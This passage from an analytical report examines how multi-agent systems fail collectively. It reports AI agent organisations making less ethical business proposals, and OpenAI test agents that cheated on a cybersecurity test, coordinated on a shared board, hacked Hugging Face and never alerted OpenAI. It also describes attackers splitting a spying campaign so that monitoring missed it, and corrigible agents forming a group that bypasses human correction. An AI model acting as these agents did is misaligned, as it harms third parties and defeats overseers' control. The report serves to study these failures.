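In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and to organisations of agents running on that model, a comparison that most of these experiments lack. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants on a business problem modelled on a US enforcement case. In one, they had to increase the profits of a regional bank, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, they wrote software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

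Each task rewarded unethical choices. For example, false news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The experimenters ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. A language model graded the consultancy proposals against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave. The experimenters also measured the share of false articles the software recommended and the share of sepsis cases it missed.

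On average, the organisations did better than single agents at the business goals but worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score, but with refusals removed it was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

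The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent divided the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, completed them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. Reviewers did not reliably help. In one news run, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

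This is the clearest evidence here against explaining a group's behaviour by the habits of its model alone. Acceptable conduct was non-compositional in these tasks, meaning that a system can lack it even when every component has it. But the comparison changed several things at once, including each agent's role and how much of the problem it saw. The experimenters made the two setups more alike by listing the organisation's roles in the single agent's instructions and asking it to simulate their discussion. They also tried 90 organisations of different sizes and structures, and the gap between organisations and single agents did not depend strongly on structure.

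The result depended on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5. The table gives the estimated difference in score, organisation minus single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
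| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

In two of the three settings, the newer model nearly eliminated the difference. In the news task, single agents and organisations both behaved better than before, but the gap between them remained. Two GPT models showed little or no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation, while GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the required format, so it could hardly function as an organisation. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that, in some realistic cases, a single agent's good conduct does not carry over to a group.

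Two of Anthropic's experiments also included a comparison in which agents did not interact. In one experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every episode, so the groups' errors came from failing to share or trust the decisive information rather than from failing to understand it.

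The other experiment shows that comparing totals can exaggerate the benefit of working together. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21. But the group generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in areas that the separate agents had not searched. Within the areas they had searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than using either alone.

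### A town of 100 agents

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a much larger system in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* Their 100 agents worked, ran businesses and set prices in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where the software accounted for every rupee. The researchers analysed 91 runs, most covering two simulated weeks and one covering 26.

Business revenue was 4.62 times as high when tourists arrived at twelve times the rate, but wages hardly changed, and business owners altered only 0.3% of their menu prices. The experimenters also gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, and almost two weeks later 96.7% of that money remained unspent. No agent planned for revenue to stop at the businesses. It stopped there because owners rarely used their power to change prices or wages and recipients rarely spent extra money.

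To find out what drove these results, Regmi and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in nine matched runs, every outcome they measured changed, including median wealth, which fell by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memory in six matched runs had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, although a small effect could easily go undetected in six runs.

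These results suggest that the model's tendencies mattered more than what the agents learned from each other. The agents also had little chance to talk, since between 94% and 97% of invitations to a conversation failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of simultaneous conversations. They still affected one another by buying, selling and paying wages. The experimenters cannot tell how much these dealings contributed to the results, because they never ran an agent alone. Mixing the two models in one town would have been a useful further test.

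Emergence World, another simulated town, did include a mixture of models, as well as populations running on a single model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that all ten Grok agents died within four days, while all ten Gemini agents survived, though with conflict and property damage towards the end. The GPT-5 mini agents also all died, but with little violence, and three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. These large differences between models fit the findings from Pokhara, but they could be due to chance because there was only one outcome for each town. The town's design also matters, because its laws were not enforced. It had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect.

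### What the test conditions contribute

Experimenters can unintentionally write the result into the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, examines 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. Six recent models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered the agents towards a particular outcome. That figure is approximate, because the models' judgements agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. Repeating some of the experiments gave more direct evidence. In one simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, a tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

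The six models also identified the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. An agent that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. In one simulation of friendships, the share of groups that followed a well-known sociological theory fell from 61% to 34% when the experimenters changed the design, partly to make the theory harder to recognise.

This criticism mainly concerns claims that simulated agents behave like people. It applies less to Anthropic or Ashery and colleagues, who study AI agents for their own sake. But whether models recognise an experiment could still affect how well its results carry over to ordinary use. For example, a model that recognises a test of conflict might negotiate more readily than it would on a real task, which is one reason to look for confirmation of Mythos 5's record outside the laboratory.

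Small design choices can also have large effects once agents react to each other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares this to the butterfly effect and argues that stronger claims need more checks on whether such choices matter. By that standard, the pricing result is among the best supported, since Fish and colleagues also varied the demand, the products, the prompts and the model. The evidence from the flooded job queue is much weaker because Anthropic gives figures for only one run, which shows that such an overload can happen but not how often. Its study also used only Claude models, in tasks that its own researchers designed.

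Studying behaviour outside an experiment avoids some of these problems if the records are good enough. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they were running, and began using it to help each other. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Albore and Garcia (2026) had a record of both what each agent wrote and what it could see before writing. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, they attribute the agents' collective behaviour to copying.

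## What did investigators find after real incidents?

Investigators rarely have records as full as those De Marzo and colleagues had of the wiki, and someone has usually named a culprit before an inquiry starts. The first explanation can be compared with the later findings in four cases: a stock-market crash, a failure at Amazon's cloud service, petrol prices in Germany and an attack by AI agents. The first three did not involve AI agents, but in all four the outcome depended on automated systems reacting to one another.

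### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Early theories included a "fat finger" (a trader's typing mistake), computer hacking and terrorism, but Compliance Week reported that a preliminary official inquiry had found no evidence of any of them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey from that June in which over 80% of US retail advisers blamed the turmoil mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell very rapidly and hold little at any one time.

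In September 2010, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They traced the crash to the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows an index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled traders, and the value of waiting E-mini buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

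A seller of that size normally sells slowly to avoid pushing the price down. In an earlier sale, the same company had used human traders and several programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May it used one program, which was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale finished in about 20 minutes.

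This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster whenever volume rose. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. At a rate of 9%, that volume corresponds to another 2,430 contracts for sale, although hardly any new buyers had arrived.

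At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, where many firms' systems had paused because prices were moving too fast. The regulators' staff noted that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many withdrew at once. This left some shares with no real buyers, and a few sellers received a penny a share, a placeholder price at which nobody had expected to trade.

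The fund's order was not enough to cause a crash on its own. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, then sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes while prices were rising. But the crash might not have happened without the order. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who were building up or reducing longer-term holdings sold over 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, sales would have come to about 45,000, fewer than the purchases. This comparison is rough, because the falling price may have attracted some of the buyers.

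The case against high-frequency traders weakened when researchers examined their accounts. In the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. The combined holdings of these 16 accounts never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The relationship between their trading and price movements, measured second by second, was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

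Traders can make a crash worse without changing how they trade. In the 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at a given price before slower traders could. In a calm market this speeds up small price changes, but when prices are already falling it can make the fall worse. An investigator looking for a malfunctioning program or a firm behaving unusually would have missed this contribution.

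CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the official report, that "there was no one culprit". Less than five years later, the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London, alleging that he had helped cause the crash. Sarao practised "spoofing", placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them.

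Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini market, several price steps away from the best offer, and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20% to 29% of the whole sell side on the day of the crash. Sarao admitted that they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the court order, that imbalance contributed to a loss of buyers, which, along with other events, contributed to the crash. The order does not find that Sarao alone caused the crash. The program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

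In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the government's theory against every order in the market, including those that never led to a trade. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship with later prices. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without him, and that even if it would not have, he could not have foreseen it. In their view, the fund's sale and the state of the market were enough to explain the crash.

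Aldrich and colleagues could not completely rule out Sarao as a cause. His orders could have mattered if other firms' programs tracked orders far from the current price and left the market because of them. Checking this would require knowing how those programs worked, which Aldrich and colleagues did not, and nobody can rerun the day without his orders.

The courts never had to decide whether Sarao caused the crash, because he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which requires proof that he did. The 2016 order imposed more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. He deserved some punishment for misleading the market for years, but the sentence was not a finding about what happened on 6 May.

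No single component was enough to cause the crash alone, but the fund company could probably have prevented it by setting a price limit or a longer selling period. According to a *New York Times* summary of the official findings, Barclays Capital supplied the selling program, but the fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, chose the settings.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

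Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, part of its system in Northern Virginia failed for more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services affected, along with thousands of websites.

AWS soon ruled out a cyberattack, according to CRN's *AWS’ 15-Hour Outage*, and pointed to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates service names into the numerical addresses of computers. Tom's Guide's *How the AWS outage happened* reported early signs of a configuration or propagation error there. Both articles were right that the problem was in DNS, but neither identified the cause, which AWS published three days after the outage.

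AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that maintain the addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A "Planner" regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of an "Enactor" put the plans into effect. The copies work independently in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one fails. On 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

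1. One copy picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. A second copy applied one of these everywhere and then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. The delayed copy reached the database's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
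4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force. The main address no longer led to any machine, and the resulting inconsistency prevented all three copies from applying another plan.

The fault was a race condition, which appears only when events happen in a particular order. If the delayed Enactor had reached the main address before the other Enactor, the newer plan would have replaced the older one. Testing a single Enactor could not have exposed the fault, because it arose only when two interacted. Engineers had to repair the system by hand.

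Investigators found a precise cause in the interaction between two copies of the same program. Each copy followed its instructions, and each would presumably have done the same in the other's position. AWS describes the fault as a latent defect in the system that manages the addresses. The claim that "no single component" was responsible is therefore true of the two running copies, but doubtful for the program they shared. It is false for Amazon, which designed the check, the clean-up and the arrangement of the three copies.

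The defect explains how the outage began, but it doesn't fully explain why it lasted 14½ hours. AWS restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, yet the outage continued for almost 12 more. Most of that extra time was due to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system must keep renewing a temporary "lease" on each physical server, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Servers that customers were already using kept running, but the leases gradually expired.

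When the database returned, the management system tried to renew leases on a huge number of servers. The requests took so long to process that they timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but its engineers eventually emptied the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

A backlog of network settings followed, so new servers started before their settings arrived. An automatic health check therefore marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and caused more capacity to be removed. Engineers stopped the removals by turning off one of the automatic responses.

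The summary is Amazon's own account, and it doesn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow. But the remedies it lists support the view that several conditions mattered. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a health check can remove, and to test how EC2 recovers. Customers controlled another condition, which was whether they kept copies of their databases in other regions. Those who did could still reach the copies there.

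### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) investigated what happened to margins at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. A station's margin is the difference between what it charges for fuel and what the fuel costs it. There had been no crash to point to a first suspect, and drivers could see the prices but not whether a person or a program had set them.

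The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when it already expects better business. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by a brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

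After stations adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted it.

This makes the petrol stations a real-world counterpart to the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, with the lone stations as the control. It also makes responsibility hard to assign. Suppose one station buys the software in March and its only rival buys it in September. The first purchase has no effect on margins, which rise only after the second. It would be strange to blame the second station alone, because it did only what the first had done, and its purchase would have had no effect without the first.

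The claim that no single component caused the outcome is stronger here than in the other cases, because neither station could have produced the increase alone. But either could have prevented it by not adopting the software. Unlike the evidence in the other cases, the evidence here comes from averages over many markets, so it cannot establish that any particular pair of stations raised prices in this way. It also doesn't show what the owners intended, or whether a program had learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

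Someone may still have had a wider view. A supplier that sells software to two rival stations can know that both use it, even if neither station knows this. A brand's headquarters can also decide for many stations at once. Whether any of these parties helped cause the increase is a separate question from whether competition law applies to them.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were the attackers, and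 publicly accepted responsibility the day after.

People at first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) put the number at about 700. The Washington Examiner reported that figure in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

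OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

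Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget left. The successor became a coordinator for the group and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that derived from the coordinator.

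Nine out of 30 is a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half of all the agents. It still suggests that the coordinator's influence went well beyond the agents it addressed directly. However, the coordinator's absence might not have stopped everything, because many agents were already pursuing the same projects before it began to organise them, most assignments came from others, and a different agent became an important coordinator of the attack.

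The agents also developed rules, such as posting "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared resources. Axios reports that one agent proposed contacting a real person but dropped the idea after another vetoed it. But none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered doing so.

It is less clear how far the group changed its members' behaviour. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and Anderson suggests that the group made individual failures worse. But he also says that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small, unrepresentative minority of the agents OpenAI had started. Their high rate of participation could be due partly to this selection and partly to the group's influence, and the number who joined doesn't show how much each contributed.

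Several human decisions contributed. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, which Wijk and colleagues describe as unintentional. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had both a possibly impossible task and a very large budget for working on it. It ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge. Anderson reports that the company had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations. He also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to serve under an orchestrator had made them more willing to defer to other agents.

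OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions, and it also accepted responsibility. These positions are consistent because a company can be responsible for an attack that no human planned. "No single component" is a fair description of the agents, but OpenAI chose the tasks, the budgets and the safeguards. OpenAI also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

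The independent investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the findings. The researchers had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Axios reports that the agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The number of participants is therefore more certain than any estimate of how much each contributed.

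### Several necessary conditions, and someone who controlled one

In three of the four cases, people first suspected a human mistake, an outside attacker or a couple of rogue agents. Investigators later attributed each of these incidents to a combination of conditions, at least one of which an organisation could have changed.

| Case | Conditions that probably all had to be present | Organisation that controlled one of them |
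|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | A nervous market, a very large sale, a program that ignored price | The fund company, which chose the program's settings |
| AWS outage | A delayed Enactor, a check made only once, a clean-up at the wrong moment | Amazon, which designed the check and the clean-up |
| Petrol prices | Local competitors, all of them using pricing software | Each station's owner, and perhaps a brand or shared supplier |
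| OpenAI agents | Agents with a motive to cheat, a way to communicate, no timely intervention | OpenAI, which set the tasks and ran the monitoring |

The pattern may partly reflect which incidents receive a thorough inquiry. Regulators and large companies investigate systems that somebody runs, so they are likely to find an organisation in control of something. The petrol stations are the exception, because no organisation ran the whole market, and it is hardest to say who should have acted there. Agents from unrelated companies that meet on the open internet would be more like the petrol stations than like Amazon's Enactors.

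Safeguards had different effects depending on how much of the system they covered. In 2010, trading firms' own pauses protected each firm but left some shares without buyers. The exchange's five-second pause applied to the whole E-mini market and was followed by a recovery. At AWS, health checks tested each piece of equipment separately and removed capacity that the service needed. An organisation can therefore contribute to a failure by taking a precaution that would be sensible if no one else took it.

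More data did not always produce a more precise explanation. Amazon explained its outage within three days; it owned both of the programs that collided and could read their code. Researchers who studied the Flash Crash had records of every trade and order in the E-mini market, but they could not see the rules the trading programs followed, and they still disagreed about Sarao's role. The CFTC later stopped giving academics access to the relevant trading data. Kirilenko and colleagues say this prevented them from directly estimating the costs that high-frequency traders impose on others.

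## Can the behaviour of the whole be predicted from its parts?

Nobody in the Flash Crash knew how every component behaved. Even that knowledge may not be enough to predict what a system's components will do together. A tiny difference in one component may change the whole outcome, the decisive information may lie in a combination of components rather than in any single one, or the calculation may take as many steps as the events it predicts.

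### Thresholds and cascades

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard example of a sensitive cascade in 1978. In it, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person will riot alone, one needs a single other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person starts, the second follows, the third sees two rioters and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

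If the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. The effect also depends on whose threshold changes. If the person who needed 60 rioters had needed 61, the riot would have stopped at 60 people.

Pólya's urn also magnifies small early differences, but those differences arise by chance. Granovetter's crowd involves no chance, so anyone who knows all 100 thresholds can easily work out the result. In practice nobody knows them that exactly, and a survey that misjudged one person's threshold by one could predict 100 rioters when there would be only one.

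AI agents may behave similarly when deciding whether to join others, as some did on the message board in July 2026 after seeing what their peers were doing. Their operator has an advantage over anyone who studies crowds, because it can copy an agent, show each copy a different number of participating peers and record which copies join. But copies of one model may all have nearly the same threshold. If 100 agents each need to see one other participant before joining, none of them will start and a trial run will look safe, but a single outsider who takes part could then lead all 100 to join.

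### Information that only a combination carries

Suppose that two agents each independently output a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and that the system they belong to fails whenever the outputs differ, which happens half the time. Someone who sees only one of the outputs still has to put the chance of failure at one half, but someone who sees both knows whether the system fails.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is what a person learns by finding out which of two equally likely things happened. Each output alone carries 0 bits of information about failure, but the two together carry 1 bit. Synergy is information that components carry jointly but not separately.

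The late delivery had the same form. If each company had been equally likely to choose either reading of "deadline", an inspector who examined only one company's agent would have learned nothing about whether the readings would match.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two components, A and B, reveal about an outcome into four parts:

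total information = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is the information that either component gives on its own. If two agents always gave the same output, and the system failed whenever that output was 1, each would carry the full bit and all of it would be redundant. Researchers can measure how much information A gives, how much B gives and how much they give together, but that yields only three equations for four unknowns, so they need a separate rule for redundancy. A common one takes the smaller of the two individual amounts. In the system that fails when outputs differ, both amounts are 0, so the whole bit is synergy. Other rules exist, and Riedl and Rosas think none is best for every purpose.

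Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about an outcome that matters to the task. This differs from Bedau's weak emergence, because the two-agent failure is pure synergy, yet anyone can derive it in one step. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on what an investigator treats as a component, which outcome the investigator chooses and how far ahead the investigator looks.

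*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Afterwards the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others had guessed or how many agents there were. If all ten react to "too low" in the same way, the total overshoots and then swings back, so a group needs members who react differently.

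Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three versions. Agents in the first received only the rules of the game. In the second, each also had a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests takes the information the group's current error carries about its next error, then subtracts the information each agent's current guess carries about that next error. A positive score means the group's error carries more information than the sum of what the individual guesses carry. This test can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If all ten agents' guesses carried the same 0.1 bit, the test would subtract a full bit. Another test checks each of the 45 possible pairs of agents for synergy and does not use the group's error.

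Riedl calculated the same scores on scrambled data to test whether high scores could arise without coordination. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess, which removed any stable roles. Another shifted agents' guesses in time, so that each agent kept its own pattern but no longer lined up with the others.

Both tests found synergy in all three versions, but the evidence comes from pooling the groups. When Riedl applied the first test to each group separately, only about 3.5% had a statistically significant score, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that such groups tend to have synergy, but it would not help an investigator tell from the records of one failed run whether synergy was involved.

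The prompt affected how predictable a group was. Riedl also measured how much any three agents' guesses revealed about the group's next error. With the plain rules, or with personas alone, the typical amount was indistinguishable from zero. When agents were told to think about the others in their group, it was clearly positive, and the most informative pair among the three revealed about as much as all three. Someone watching a few members could therefore have partly predicted these groups' errors, though the groups were not significantly more successful at the game.

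Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while agents running on a small Llama model mostly failed to stop overshooting. The work covers only one simple game, and the test on pairs would miss synergy that requires three or more agents. Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation, which would cover every kind of synergy, intractable for six or more components because the number of terms grows so fast.

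### Predictions that require every step

The R pentomino in the Game of Life is hard to predict, although the game's rule is simple and the starting state is fully known. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) provides a way to study the same difficulty in systems of AI tools. It describes a system as a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating which capabilities together produce a new one. To find everything the system can do, one applies every rule whose requirements the system meets, adds the new capabilities and repeats until nothing changes.

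Spera gives the example of an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the user's profile, and gains ten more in five rounds. The last is offering a discounted package, which it can do only once it can book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

A computer can do this quickly, because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rules, but each round depends on the one before. Spera's proof implies that deciding whether a system will ever gain a particular capability is "P-complete". This means that if many computers working in parallel could drastically shorten the task, they could do the same for every problem that has a reasonably efficient solution. Most computer scientists doubt that they can, so in the worst case there is probably no way to get the answer much faster than by working through the rounds.

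Spera further infers that separate checks on agents, or on pairs of them, cannot detect new capabilities. That does not follow, because the result limits how fast a check can be, not how much of the system it must cover. The result also assumes a complete list of rules. Nobody has one for agents that run on language models, so predicting what they will do usually means running them, which takes roughly as many resources as the real thing.

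### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Spera uses the same model to prove that safety is non-compositional, meaning that two agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of them forbidden. Suppose that one agent can read a company's confidential files and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can, because a leak requires both abilities.

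The proof is very small for such a broad title, and Spera admits that the phenomenon was already known. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe components always make a safe system. A company relies on that claim if it tests each agent alone and then connects them. Testing each agent more thoroughly would not help, because each one is safe alone.

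The counterexample does not show how often such combinations occur. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. These records came from general tests of tool use, so they suggest that such steps are common but do not show how many are dangerous.

The proof also depends on what each agent is tested for. If the company banned every agent from reading confidential files, no combination of approved agents could leak one, but no agent could do work that involved those files. A less drastic policy is to check each group before connecting its members, which is quick if the rules are known. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can be infeasible. If a harmful task has 20 steps, and each step can use either of two tools, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) minimal sets of 20 tools, meaning sets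 that make the task possible but would not if any tool were removed. Spera states a theorem that even recognising one such set is computationally hard, but this appears to be a mistake, because it is enough to remove each tool in turn and check whether the task is still possible.

Attackers have already exploited the fact that individually safe steps can be harmful together. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the divided tasks. The harm came from the tasks in combination, but the hackers had planned all of it, so non-compositional harm can still have an obvious culprit.

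### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A group can also lack a good property that all its members have. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

In the model, each agent can act immediately, ask a human and accept the answer, or switch itself off. The human knows what each action is worth but sometimes chooses badly. An agent is individually corrigible if, with every other agent switched off, it expects to do at least as well by asking as by either alternative.

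In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and their results are weighted in the same proportions. The table shows each agent's expected gain, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 switches off |
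|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects to gain slightly more from asking (0.49) than from launching (0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 is off. But if both intend to ask, agent 1 can raise its expected gain from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead, because asking would give the human a chance to run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Neither can then do better by switching alone, although both would expect more if both asked.

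The margins are tiny, partly because these agents are barely corrigible to begin with. With this much uncertainty, an agent stops asking once it expects a gain above 0.5, and these agents expect 0.48. However, Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two results.

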